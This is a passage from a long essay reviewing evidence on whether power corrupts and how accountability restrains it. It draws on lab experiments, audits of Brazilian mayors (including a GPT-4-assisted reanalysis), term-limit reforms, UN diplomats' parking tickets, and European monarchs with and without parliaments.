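Rus warns that judging leaders only by outcomes can even do harm. Earlier studies had linked this practice to more office politics, less compromise in negotiations and a tendency to put more resources into failing projects. A leader whose bonus depends on a project's final result has a reason not to abandon it. Process accountability has limits too. According to Rus, people think more carefully and look for the most defensible choice when they do not know their judges' views. People who know those views may simply prepare the explanation the judges want to hear.

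People also differ in how they want others to judge them. *Perilous and Unaccountable*, by Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan, reports 13 studies with 26,880 observations. Eight of the studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Dominant people, who get their way through force and intimidation, were more willing to take risks at others' expense. They also cared more about results than about how they reached them, and preferred to be judged on results (outcome accountability). If such people often rise to the top, as the British research on COVID-19 rules suggested, leaders who design their own oversight will tend to choose outcome accountability, which is the less effective kind.

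Accountability also seems to work better when the supervisor has more power. In two studies, de Waal, Rink and Stoker (2015) found that supervisors inside an organisation restrained employees more than outside ones did. Their working paper for the Dutch central bank, *How internal and external supervisors influence employees' self-serving decisions*, attributed this to the greater power that internal supervisors' position gives them over employees. This suggests that external watchdogs are at a disadvantage, and that the problem is worse with chief executives and heads of government, who may have nobody above them inside the organisation. Voters can remove an elected leader, but only while that leader still wants to be re-elected.

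### When a leader might lose the position

A leader who could lose power has a reason to be careful with it. In four studies, powerful people behaved more unethically than powerless people only when their power was stable. The researchers attributed this to stable power changing people's attitudes to risk.

However, Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky found in *Something to Lose and Nothing to Gain* (2011) that people with insecure power took more risks than people with secure power. So did people with no prospect of escaping powerlessness. The four studies included blackjack and a balloon-inflating game, and the researchers thought stress was the reason for the extra risk-taking. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because if insecurity makes powerful people more willing to take risks, that willingness should not make them more honest.

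Insecurity can also make leaders hostile. Brady and colleagues describe earlier research in which dominant leaders who feared losing their rank protected themselves at their group's expense, by withholding useful information and keeping skilled members from influencing the group's work. *Serving the Self From the Seat of Power*, a review of research on self-interested leaders, likewise lists threats among the predictors of self-interested behaviour. Leaders' doubts about their own competence can have a similar effect, and other experiments found that powerful people became less aggressive when researchers boosted their self-image.

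One way to reconcile caution with hostility is to ask whether good behaviour would help the leader keep the position. Let *V* be the value of the position to her, *q*₀ the chance of losing it if she behaves well, and *q*₁ the chance of losing it if she abuses it. The average cost of abuse to her is then

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) · *V*

Suppose a leader's position is worth 100 to her. If her chance of losing it is 10 per cent when she behaves well and 60 per cent when she abuses her power, abuse reduces the position's expected value by 50. Now suppose a popular rival appears, and the chances rise to 60 and 70 per cent. She is less secure than before, but abuse now reduces the expected value by only 10. If she can protect herself by sabotaging the rival, behaving badly may even make her more likely to keep her position. To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary leaders' chance of losing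 power separately from how much that chance depends on their conduct.

### Power over others and control over one's own life

A promotion usually brings power over other people and personal control, since a manager can often decide when to start work or which projects to take on. Three surveys, with 1,795 people in total, were designed to separate the two. The largest share of the evidence on rank comes from the third survey, in which 557 Polish employees rated their power and control on six-point scales. They rated their verbal aggression and exploitativeness on seven-point scales, using statements such as "I'm perfectly willing to profit at the expense of others".

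| Average rating | Ordinary employees | Low and middle managers | Senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over others | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Personal control | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Verbal aggression | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Exploitativeness | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Senior managers had much more power over others than ordinary employees and somewhat more personal control, but they were only slightly more aggressive and exploitative, and neither of those two differences was statistically significant. Among people with similar personal control, those with more power were more aggressive and exploitative, while among people with similar power, those with more control were less so. Because promotion brings both power and control, the two tendencies largely cancelled out.

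The first survey, of 793 Polish adults, found the same for verbal aggression. In the second, of 445 American employees, power over others predicted more exploitativeness. Personal control was associated with less, but this result fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

If power over others and personal control do have opposite effects, studies that ignore personal control will underestimate the harm done by power over others. An organisation could also give its staff more say over their own work without giving them more say over anyone else's. But the surveys measured everything at once and relied on self-reports. Someone who reports a lot of power over others but little control over her own life may have been domineering and resentful before her promotion. The researchers acknowledge that being antisocial may lead people to feel more powerful and less in control, rather than those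 feelings making them antisocial.

A 2009 experiment by Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel compared power over others with freedom from others' influence. Among the 113 participants, power over others reduced stereotyping and independence increased it, while both made people more inclined to act. Stapel invented data in other work. Mayiwar and Lai's *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) repeated the experiment with 295 people. Those with power over others again stereotyped less than those with independence, but the effects were much smaller and neither group differed significantly from a neutral one. The replication found no significant effect on readiness to act.

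The original researchers argued in an invited reply, *Social and Personal Power*, that these results largely supported them. They attributed the weaker effect on stereotyping to an unreliable measure, and the missing effect on action to a change in the instructions. They also counted the similar readiness to act under both kinds of power as a success. That is weak support, because readiness to act would also be similar if neither kind of power had any effect.

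The experiment also differed from the surveys in that power over others was the more benign kind. This may be partly because independence is not quite the same as personal control. A nurse who relies on her colleagues all day may still feel in control of her life. Even so, the experiment is not good evidence that personal control makes people kinder.

### Choosing people with better values

These conditions don't cover the choice of leader. The best-known case for choosing better people comes from research by Katherine DeCelles and three co-authors. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they studied moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. People with a weak moral identity were more self-interested when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one were less self-interested when they felt powerful. Sturm and Antonakis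 cite this research as a sign that the effects of power can be paradoxical.

This fits the idea that power lets people act more on what they already care about. In *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior*, Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2010) concluded from two experiments and a survey that power affects how far leaders follow their own beliefs about good leadership rather than outside cues, and does not in itself make them selfish. If so, a board would have less to fear from giving power to a chief executive who thinks leaders should put their staff first.

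Tost (2015) suggests in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?* that real positions of power may make people feel responsible for others and therefore respond more to their needs. She suspects that the usual laboratory methods hide this effect. Writing an essay about power, for example, can make participants think of assertiveness, but it doesn't give them anyone to look after.

But in the Swiss pay experiments, where leaders could take real money from real followers, honesty did not protect leaders as their power grew. Moral identity might work better, since someone can tell the truth without caring much about being good. However, the chance to take real money is closer to the temptation a new minister or executive faces than a few minutes of feeling powerful. So choosing people with good values may help, but as an addition to oversight rather than a replacement for it.

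### How firm the conditions are

The evidence is strongest for accountability, which restrained people in studies by several research groups using different tasks. The size of the effect is much less certain. Rus had only about 20 leaders in each group, too few to have a good chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The difference she found among powerful leaders was about that large, so a repeat with several hundred people would probably find a smaller one.

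Overlapping groups of researchers ran the legitimacy experiments on boldness and hypocrisy, and both sets of experiments relied partly on participants' memories of power. A stronger test would need an independent team to assign people real positions, fairly or unfairly, and then watch what they do with money. By contrast, the surveys on personal control had plenty of participants, but the researchers did not control who had power.

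The effects of security are less settled than those of legitimacy or accountability, since researchers disagree about whether it increases or reduces risk-taking. Making leaders easier to remove could therefore backfire, especially if they can be removed even when they behave well.

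## Mayors who cannot be re-elected and diplomats who cannot be fined

In the laboratory, leaders who expected to explain their decisions kept less for themselves, but only lottery entries were at stake. Term limits and diplomatic immunity let researchers test whether accountability also restrains people with real power.

### Auditors sent out by lottery

Brazilian municipalities spend large sums of federal money on schools, clinics and roads, and the mayor has a great deal of say over how the money is spent. In May 2003 the federal government began auditing this spending in randomly chosen municipalities (Ferraz and Finan, 2011, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*). The federal comptroller's office (CGU) chose the municipalities by lot at the national lottery drawings, with journalists and party representatives watching. It then sent 10 to 15 auditors to each place for about a week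 to examine the accounts, inspect the municipality's public works and ask residents for complaints.

The auditors examined money transferred from 2001 onwards, so mayors had made many of the decisions before they knew anyone would check. This matters because a mayor who expects an audit can hide things.

Brazilian mayors have been able to serve two consecutive terms since a 1997 constitutional amendment. Mayors who began their first term in 2001 could therefore run again in 2004, while those who began their second could not. Second-term mayors may return after sitting out one term, but only 12 per cent of those barred in 2004 won the office back in 2008.

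Ferraz and Finan read the audit reports and counted an irregularity as corruption if money had disappeared or been spent on goods that never arrived, if the municipality had paid more than the market price, or if it had rigged a contract and the public got nothing for it. In Itapetinga, for example, the municipality advertised contracts for school lunches one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time. Ferraz and Finan then calculated the share of audited money that was involved in corruption.

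Ferraz and Finan analysed 476 municipalities and found at least one case of corruption in 79 per cent of them. Corruption took up 7.4 per cent of the audited money under second-term mayors and 5.5 per cent under first-term mayors, a reduction they put at 27 per cent. When they allowed for differences between mayors and towns, the gap grew from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. On average, a second-term mayor stole about $55,000 more than a first-term mayor.

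### More experienced, and better at winning

Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways too. They have held the office for four years longer, and they have won it twice. Ferraz and Finan therefore write the gap as a sum:

gap = effect of losing the chance of re-election + effect of experience + difference in ability

The effect of experience is the difference between what second-term mayors take and what the same people would have taken in a first term with no prospect of a second. Ferraz and Finan have in mind mayors who learn how to steal and build up the contacts for it. But if four years of power had worsened a mayor's character, the effect of experience would include that too. The difference in ability covers the possibility that politicians who are good at winning elections are also good at theft. So the terms of the sum roughly match the opportunity, change and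 selection explanations, in that order.

To account for differences in ability, Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win in 2004. The gap grew to 4.0 points. That figure is probably too high, because the published audits had helped voters remove corrupt mayors, so the first-term mayors who won were unusually honest. When they instead used first-term mayors whom they would have expected to win without the audits, the gap was 3.4 points.

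They also compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won the 2000 election with towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly lost. These towns should be much alike, except that some then had a second-term mayor and others a newcomer. The estimated gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on how they modelled the margin of victory, although the lowest estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This comparison accounts for differences between towns, but the re-elected mayors still had four more years of experience than the newcomers.

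Experience is harder to rule out, and Ferraz and Finan accept that they cannot reject it altogether as an explanation. Some of the first-term mayors had already served a term between 1989 and 1996, so they had experience but could still be re-elected. Second-term mayors were still 3.8 points more corrupt than this group, which counts against the idea that one term of power is enough to corrupt a mayor. However, the returning mayors had been out of the job for at least four years, during which old habits and contacts may have faded. When Ferraz and Finan widened the group to include former local legislators, some of whom had served until 2000, the gap was 2.7 points and no longer statistically significant.

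But if experience alone explained the difference in corruption, second-term mayors should also have committed more offences that voters rarely notice. Ferraz and Finan counted such offences separately as mismanagement. Examples include contracts that had too few bidders even though the clinic was built, and health money spent on teachers' salaries. First-term and second-term mayors did not differ in mismanagement. First-term mayors also worked harder at things voters can see. In the election year, they were 14 percentage points more likely than second-term mayors to obtain a federal grant for public works.

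### Towns without a radio station or a judge

The gap was almost 10 points in towns with no local radio station or newspaper, but only 1.4 points in towns that had one. It was about 5 points in towns without a judge and 1 point in towns with one. The result for judges makes sense because mayors can be prosecuted in either term, so where the threat of prosecution is strong, it matters less that voters can no longer vote them out.

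The result for the media is more surprising, since one might expect elections to discipline mayors best where voters are well informed. In Ferraz and Finan's model, a corrupt mayor in his first term can take a gain *r* now and lose the election, or behave well and hope for a second term worth *B* to him. Suppose there is a chance *τ* that voters will find out what sort of man he is however well he behaves. He then behaves only if

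*r* ≤ (1 − *τ*) · *B*

If *B* is 100 and nobody is likely to expose him, a first-term mayor will pass up any theft worth less than 100. If local journalists have a 60 per cent chance of exposing him anyway, good behaviour is worth only 40 to him and he will take anything above that. Many corrupt mayors also lose the election because they are exposed, so those who reach a second term are more honest on average. Both effects narrow the gap between first-term and second-term mayors, and the estimates fit this. Where there were local media, second-term mayors stole about 5 points less than elsewhere, and first-term mayors about 3 points more.

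This finding supports the theory of re-election incentives less than it appears to. Ferraz and Finan note that if journalists expose what a mayor does rather than what he is like, their model predicts a larger gap in towns with media, so the theory could have explained either result. The finding is better evidence against experience as the explanation, because experience gives no obvious reason for the gap to depend on whether a town has a radio station. The gap also disappeared where the mayor's own party held 55 per cent of the local council. A first-term mayor with that much support could be fairly confident of re-election, and seems to have stolen as freely as one who could not run again.

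### GPT-4 reads the audit reports

The Brazilian programme continued for years after the period Ferraz and Finan studied, but reading its reports by hand is slow. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to analyse 2,197 reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. For each question, such as how much money had gone missing, their software picked the two passages in each report that seemed most relevant, and GPT-4 answered from those.

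Its estimates of the share of corrupt spending had a correlation of 0.47 with those of Ferraz and Finan. Datasets that different teams had coded by hand correlated with one another at only 0.48 to 0.71. Whether an audit report describes corruption or incompetence is evidently a matter of judgment, even when people rather than software classify it.

Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor. But neither the number of corrupt acts nor the share of money involved, which was Ferraz and Finan's main measure, differed significantly. The new estimate for the share of money was small and precise enough to rule out the original one. In close elections, the gap was also small and not significantly different from zero.

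The difference depended mostly on the years. For the audits of 2003 and 2004, Dahis and colleagues found about the same gap as Ferraz and Finan. The gap was close to zero from 2005 to 2012 and large again from 2013 to 2015. GPT-4's mistakes are unlikely to have made the gap disappear, because two datasets made without it also show almost no gap after 2004. So the original result holds for the mayors in the original study, but not for Brazilian mayors in every period.

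Dahis and colleagues considered several explanations. Second-term mayors had not become more likely to seek higher office, which would have given them a reason to avoid corruption. Some evidence suggested that the Workers' Party, which grew quickly after winning the presidency in 2002, had brought in more corrupt newcomers. A more likely cause is prosecution. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk dropped sharply for those elected in 2012. When courts were active, mayors in both terms risked prosecution, so the chance of re-election made less difference.

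If the change explanation were right and four extra years in office made mayors more corrupt, second-term mayors should have stolen more between 2005 and 2012 too. Power may have changed them while prosecutors kept them in check, but then a moderate risk of prosecution was enough to cancel out the change.

### Chilean mayors who lost their next election

A reform in Chile let researchers compare the same mayors before and after they lost the chance to stand again, whereas studies in Brazil have to compare different mayors. Chile's new term limits counted terms already served, so about a third of mayors unexpectedly became ineligible mid-term. *Does electoral accountability matter?* (García Cornejo and Hélie, 2026) followed municipal purchases from 2016 to 2024. After the reform, the share of purchases that these mayors' administrations made through discretionary procedures rose by 9 to 17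 per cent.

The increase was mostly in consultancy services and items for private use. Purchases for health and education did not rise, so it is unlikely that departing mayors were hurrying to finish useful projects. Since the same people were in office throughout, neither selection nor experience can easily explain a sudden shift.

This evidence is cleaner than the Brazilian comparison, but it concerns milder conduct. Discretionary purchasing makes theft easier but is not itself theft. The law also applied to long-serving mayors, some of whom may have resented a rule that changed halfway through their term. Mayors who have always known when they must leave might behave better.

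The reform also brought no visible benefit later. After the affected mayors left, discretionary purchasing returned to its earlier level but did not fall below it. García Cornejo and Hélie conclude that removing electoral incentives did immediate harm, while forcing mayors out brought only limited gains in the short term.

### Corruption that takes years to build

Other evidence favours term limits. In Portugal's 2013 municipal elections, the law barred some mayors from standing again while similar mayors could run. Rodriguez (2025), in *Effectiveness of Term Limits Combating Administrative Corruption*, found far fewer corruption offences among career public servants, rather than mayors, where the mayor had to leave. The proposed reason is a "shrinking horizon". An official who helps a mayor do something illegal expects favours over the following years, which a departing mayor cannot provide.

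*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017), by Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci, compares Italian towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost. It reports worse results from public contracts under the longer-serving mayors, which suggests that mayors and local firms gradually learn to collude.

In *Term limits and corruption*, Tsur (2026) tries to weigh the two effects against each other in American states. Weaker accountability near the end of a governor's time in office can make corrupt acts up to 28 per cent more frequent, but shorter tenures keep governors from building large corrupt networks, so each act costs less. If the number of acts rises by 28 per cent, their average cost has to fall by more than about 22 per cent (1 − 1/1.28) for the total cost to go down. Tsur concludes that the average cost falls enough that stricter term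 limits go with less corruption overall.

However, this conclusion relies on each state's economic growth as a stand-in for the cost of corruption, because corruption and growth tend to move in opposite directions. Growth also depends on many other things, such as oil prices and migration, so the direction of the trade-off is more believable than its size.

Both effects can occur together, because a final term reduces voters' control over a mayor and also makes the mayor less useful to a corrupt partner. Theft that a mayor can commit alone should therefore increase in a final term, while schemes that depend on years of exchanged favours should shrink.

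The Brazilian figures are compatible with this, even though rigged contracts, which normally need a partner, accounted for 1.7 of the 1.9 points between first-term and second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan found that the winning firms usually belonged to the mayor's circle or family, or existed only on paper, and a relative does not need the promise of ten years of contracts to cooperate. Their data also don't cover third or fourth terms, when networks like those in Italy would have had longer to grow.

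### Whether an audit prevents the next theft

Brazil's audit lottery picked some municipalities more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares towns audited for the first time with towns that had been audited before. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action, such as a police operation or the conviction of a mayor, 20 per cent more likely. It had no detectable effect on mismanagement.

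Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours. Avis and colleagues found that each additional audit in a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in towns with an AM radio station, but they found no such effect in towns without local media. They repeat a story from an activist's blog about the mayor of Satubinha, whom police arrested in 2010 after an audit. When the radio announced the arrest, the mayor of nearby São Bento reportedly left town in a small aeroplane.

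The audits could have deterred corruption because mayors feared losing votes or because they feared legal penalties. If votes were the main reason, audits should have had less effect on second-term mayors, who no longer needed them. Avis and colleagues found no clear difference between the terms, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Using a fuller statistical model, they attributed 72 per cent of the reduction in corruption to fear of legal penalties and other consequences unrelated to elections.

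Mayors who had been audited before did not switch to other types of fraud or move spending into areas where corruption is harder to detect, though some may have learned to hide their thefts better. The reduction of 8 per cent is modest. Depending on the state, a mayor had between a 9 and a 26 per cent chance of an audit during a four-year term, so many could still expect to get away with corruption.

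### Parking under diplomatic immunity

Diplomatic immunity once meant that nobody could make United Nations diplomats in New York pay their parking tickets. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, with fines of over $18 million.

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, treat illegal parking by diplomats as a small form of corruption, the abuse of an official privilege for private convenience. The most common offence, 43 per cent of the total, was stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking somebody's driveway or business entrance. The owner could do nothing about it, which gave the diplomat a petty kind of power over them.

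All the diplomats had the same immunity, and most worked at missions within a mile of the UN, yet they behaved very differently. The table shows unpaid tickets per diplomat per year and an index of corruption in their home country, where higher numbers mean more corruption.

| Home country | Before November 2002 | After November 2002 | Corruption index, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 | −1.07 |
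| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Colombia | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 | −2.35 |

Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally left more tickets unpaid. Allowing for the size of each mission, Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's goes with about 80 per cent fewer violations. The pattern held after they accounted for national income, and for tickets issued at night and well away from the UN, when the diplomat was probably not working. But Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly good score for corruption, and Colombia had no unpaid tickets despite a poor one.

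Fisman and Miguel attribute the differences to norms that diplomats brought from home. Some governments may also have punished diplomats who embarrassed them, although a search of European news found little interest in the subject, and a former city official said that missions rarely, if ever, disciplined anyone over parking. Corrupt countries might also have picked unusually corrupt people for a comfortable posting in New York. Fisman and Miguel doubt that this mattered much, but they could not test it rigorously. Immunity alone did not make everyone misbehave, since Norwegian and Swedish diplomats had it too and left no tickets unpaid.

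In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98 per cent. The diplomats' upbringing and character cannot have changed in a few weeks, so the fall is very direct evidence that penalties restrain behaviour. The effect may have been so much larger than that of audits in Brazil because the penalty was quick and almost certain.

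### Restraint on people who may already have changed

In the model from the Swiss pay experiments, leaders break a norm when the gain *l* from each unit they take is greater than the psychological cost *c*. Elections, courts and the loss of number plates add an expected penalty *p*, so an official breaks the norm only if

*l* > *c* + *p*

The studies of mayors and diplomats mainly show what happens when *p* changes. If an official starts to steal because *p* has fallen, then *c* must already have been smaller than *l*, and fear of the penalty had kept him honest. That supports the opportunity explanation but doesn't explain why *c* was so small. A Chilean mayor who began to misuse the budget after the reform may have had few scruples when he first ran, or he may have lost them during his years in office.

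The parking records come closest to settling this, because Fisman and Miguel could track individual diplomats over time. The longer diplomats had been in New York, the more tickets they left unpaid. The article gives the increase as 8.4 per cent a month, but the calculation used the logarithm of the number of months, so the figure means that doubling the length of stay goes with about 6 per cent more violations. The proportional increase was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who had started from a very low level, and it happened almost entirely before the city began to enforce the rules.

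Fisman and Miguel suggest that living without enforcement changed the diplomats themselves, partly wearing down the standards they had brought with them. But newcomers may also park legally at first because they don't yet know that tickets have no consequences, in which case their standards need not have changed. Diplomats who stay for years may also differ from those who leave early. When Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with his own earlier record, the difference between diplomats from honest and corrupt countries was no longer statistically significant.

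## European monarchs with and without parliaments, 990 to 1800

The mayors in Brazil and the diplomats in New York had modest powers, and others could ultimately restrain them. Acton was thinking of popes and kings, but anyone can support or attack his maxim by choosing the right ruler. People who agree with him often cite famous tyrants such as Nero, who had his own mother killed. People remember Nero because he was unusual, and most of what they know comes from Tacitus, Suetonius and Cassius Dio, who all wrote under later dynasties. Two of the three were senators, members of a class Nero had persecuted. Marcus Aurelius held much the same powers for nineteen years and left a reputation for self-restraint, which owes something to his good relations with the senate.

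Studying every reign, not just the notorious ones, removes the first of these problems but not the chroniclers' bias. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) did this in *History's Masters* for 13 European states, from Portugal to Russia and Turkey, between the late tenth century and about 1800. They asked whether a monarch's ability mattered, and whether it mattered less when a parliament could stop him.

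### Grading 339 reigns

The grades come from *The Influence of Monarchs* (1913) by Frederick Adams Woods, a lecturer in biology at MIT. Using reference books and national histories, he graded each ruler's intellect as plus, minus or in between. He graded the condition of the state during each reign the same way, considering its finances, armed forces, trade, farming, law and order, territory and prestige, but not its art or science. He felt able to grade both for 339 reigns. He judged 123 of those rulers clearly capable and 128 clearly incapable, roughly the balance one might expect when rulers inherit their position.

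Woods tried to grade intellect without regard to moral traits, so a clever murderer could earn a plus. He did not always succeed. His notes on Carlos III of Spain, whom he rated highly, call the king "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere".

Ottinger and Voigtländer added two outcomes that did not depend on Woods's opinion, the changes during a reign in a state's land area and in the urban population within its borders. Among rulers of the same state, one whose ability was one standard deviation higher (a little less than one of Woods's grades) had a state performance 0.62 standard deviations higher and gained about 11 per cent more territory. However, historians may call a king clever because his country did well, so the researchers needed differences in ability that were unrelated to how the country was doing.

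### Inbreeding as a natural experiment

European thrones usually passed to the eldest son or the nearest relative, whether or not he was fit to rule. Most of these monarchs therefore did not compete for power as mayors do, so ambition explains much less about who held it. Royal families also married their own relatives for centuries, which raised their children's risk of intellectual disability. Ottinger and Voigtländer found no evidence that the families knew of this risk, and none of the six historians of European monarchy they wrote to had seen any.

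The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene are both copies of the same gene in one ancestor. Suppose a child's parents are first cousins. The cousins share a pair of grandparents, who are the child's great-grandparents. Each gene copy has a one-in-two chance of passing from parent to child, so a particular copy in a great-grandparent reaches the child through the father with probability (1/2)³, and through the mother with the same probability. The two great-grandparents have four copies between them, so the coefficient is

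4 × (1/2)³ × (1/2)³ = 1/16 = 6.25 per cent

The inbreeding coefficient is 12.5 per cent for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister. Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, had a coefficient of 25.36 per cent, although his parents were only uncle and niece. The rest came from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. Carlos did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Woods called him an "imbecile". Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 per cent.

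Family trees were available for 238 of the graded rulers. Among these, one standard deviation more inbreeding went with a ruler 0.314 standard deviations less able and a state performance 0.253 standard deviations lower. If inbreeding harmed states only by making their rulers less able, the effect of ability is the ratio of the two:

0.253 / 0.314 ≈ 0.8

So a ruler who was one standard deviation more able improved the state's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations. The same method gives gains of 16 per cent in territory and 14 per cent in urban population.

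The weak point is the assumption that inbreeding affected states only through rulers' ability. *European monarchs' cognitive ability and state performance* (2026), a Sex, Drugs and Economics blog post about the study, gives the example of unstable succession, which inbreeding might also cause. More inbred rulers had slightly fewer children, but allowing for this lowered the estimate only from 0.81 to 0.72. Royal families may also have married relatives when their state was already in trouble. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from earlier generations, which a ruler's parents did not know about, and the estimates barely changed.

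### Rulers whom parliaments could stop

Ottinger and Voigtländer used two historical reference works to score the constraints on each state's ruler in each year, from 1 (no regular limits) to 7. England fell from 5 to 1 in 1629, when Charles I began to govern without a parliament. They counted a ruler as constrained if the state's average score from ten to five years before the reign was above 4 (substantial limits). Using earlier years prevents a ruler's own successes or failures from affecting the score, but it also means that a king who inherited a strong parliament and then dissolved it still counts as constrained.

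The table shows how much more a state gained during a reign when its ruler was one standard deviation abler.

| Outcome and method | Unconstrained rulers | Constrained rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, using inbreeding | 14% | −4% |
| Urban population, using inbreeding | 16% | −7% |
| Territory, simple comparison | 10% | 0% |
| Urban population, simple comparison | 10% | 14% |

Neither negative figure differs clearly from zero. Ottinger and Voigtländer conclude that ability mattered only where rulers were largely unconstrained. Three of the four rows fit this conclusion, but the last does not, because in the simple comparison cities grew at least as much under an able constrained ruler as under an able unconstrained one. That comparison is more open to bias, though it also covers about 90 more reigns.

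There were also very few constrained rulers, about 5 per cent of 332 reigns, or roughly 16, according to the *Supplement to History's Masters*. The estimates using inbreeding cover only 206 reigns in all, and among constrained rulers inbreeding predicts ability too weakly for a precise estimate. These figures alone would support the finding only weakly.

A second measure of constraint gives it better support. Other historians had counted the share of years in each century in which a state's parliament met. Calling this share *m*, Ottinger and Voigtländer's estimate of the extra territory gained by a ruler one standard deviation abler is, in per cent,

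23.8 − 42.8 · *m*

Without a parliament, the abler ruler gains about 24 per cent more. The advantage falls to 13 per cent if parliament meets one year in four, and disappears if it meets in a little over half the years. Measuring constraint by how often parliament met includes many more reigns with some degree of constraint. With this measure, the simple comparisons also show that ability mattered less where parliaments met often, for cities as well as territory.

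However, parliaments were not assigned to states at random. Strong ones developed mainly in north-western Europe after the sixteenth century, and England is the clearest example. There, a monarch's ability was closely related to state performance before 1600 and unrelated afterwards. Parliament is a plausible reason for the change, but not the only one. The border data cover only Europe, and an island kingdom that had lost its lands in France had little European territory left to win or lose, whoever was on the throne.

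### The same restraint on good and bad kings

If the finding is right, a strong parliament would have protected Spain from much of the harm done under Carlos II but also prevented some of the improvements under Carlos III. Unchecked power makes a country's fate depend more on the king's abilities, because nobody can overrule him. This requires no change in the king, unlike the amplification that Sabey compared to caffeine.

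This does not show whether states did better on average with constrained rulers. Under rulers of average ability, constrained states had about 20 per cent more growth in urban population, but the estimate is imprecise, and territory did not clearly differ. A country that could count on able monarchs would have had a reason to leave them unconstrained, but hereditary monarchies could not ensure this. Woods's grades suggest they got incapable rulers about as often as capable ones.

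The study is also about competence, not corruption. More capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles, and most of their gains in urban population came from capturing cities rather than from growth in the cities they already had. These gains count as good performance in the study, but the people in the captured cities may not have seen them that way.

Evidence on how the monarchs' subjects lived is thinner. Ottinger and Voigtländer had an assistant search Woods's text and encyclopedias for changes in living conditions and in public liberty, such as changes in serfdom or the persecution of minorities. Living conditions improved more under abler rulers, and the evidence that liberty did too was weaker. The researchers assumed nothing had changed where the sources mentioned no change, and they did not test whether parliaments affected living conditions or liberty.

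A parliament that could limit the damage from a king's stupidity could probably also limit the damage from his greed or cruelty, though this goes beyond the study's finding. The study supports restraining rulers, but it doesn't show whether power changed them, because nobody graded them for greed before and after they took the throne.

### How far to trust Woods

Woods believed that talent was hereditary and that marriages among successful royal families produced better rulers. This belief would have led him to overrate inbred monarchs, so the finding that they were less able is harder to attribute to his bias. A more serious problem is that he graded both the rulers and their states, so a military victory could have raised both grades. Oddly, when a country had no monarch, as under Oliver Cromwell, he recorded low ability because he assumed the absent monarch must have been weak. These cases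 affect the simple comparisons but not the ones that use inbreeding.

Ottinger and Voigtländer had a research assistant grade the rulers again, using encyclopedias instead of Woods. Of 171 rulers, the assistant gave 98 the same grade and 20 the opposite one, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.52. This agreement looks moderate, though they describe it as high. When they used the new grades for both rulers and states, the association between rulers' ability and states' performance fell from 0.62 to 0.46. Encyclopedias may also repeat the prejudices of the histories that Woods read.

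Part of the result does not depend on his grades. Each additional standard deviation of inbreeding in a ruler was associated with a loss of about 5 per cent in territory and 4 per cent in urban population. To see how often chance would produce losses this large, the researchers shuffled the inbreeding coefficients among the rulers of each state 1,000 times. Only 2 per cent of the shuffles gave a larger loss of territory, but nearly 11 per cent gave a larger loss of urban population.

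The urban figures have another weakness. Historians have estimates of city sizes only every fifty or a hundred years, so Ottinger and Voigtländer filled in the years between by assuming steady growth. The average reign lasted about 19 years, so the figures can hardly reflect what a king did to his own cities. Both outcomes that don't depend on Woods's judgment largely measure conquest.

### City growth under absolutist princes

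An older paper, De Long and Shleifer's *Princes and Merchants* (1993), bears more directly on whether unrestrained rulers were bad for the people they ruled. It divides western Europe into nine regions and the years from 1050 to 1800 into five periods. It classes a region as absolutist if the prince could change the law at will, so that nobody's property was safe from him. The other regions had constitutional monarchies, merchant republics or feudal kings too weak to impose their will. The paper uses the number of people living in cities of more than 30,000 as a rough measure of prosperity.

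They estimated that a century of absolutist rule left a region with about 178,000 fewer people in large cities than a century without it. That is a big effect, since all such cities in western Europe had 4.7 million inhabitants in 1650. But its size depends on the method. The article's introduction gives 120,000, and the estimate falls to 80,000 if lasting differences between regions are not accounted for. It is 89,000 with another set of population figures and without royal capitals, which could grow rich on taxes from the countryside.

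Six regions changed from one kind of government to the other. The table shows how much their large cities grew on average, in thousands of people, after allowing for the general trend in each period.

| Region | Without an absolutist prince | Under an absolutist prince |
|---|---|---|
| England | 695 | 41 |
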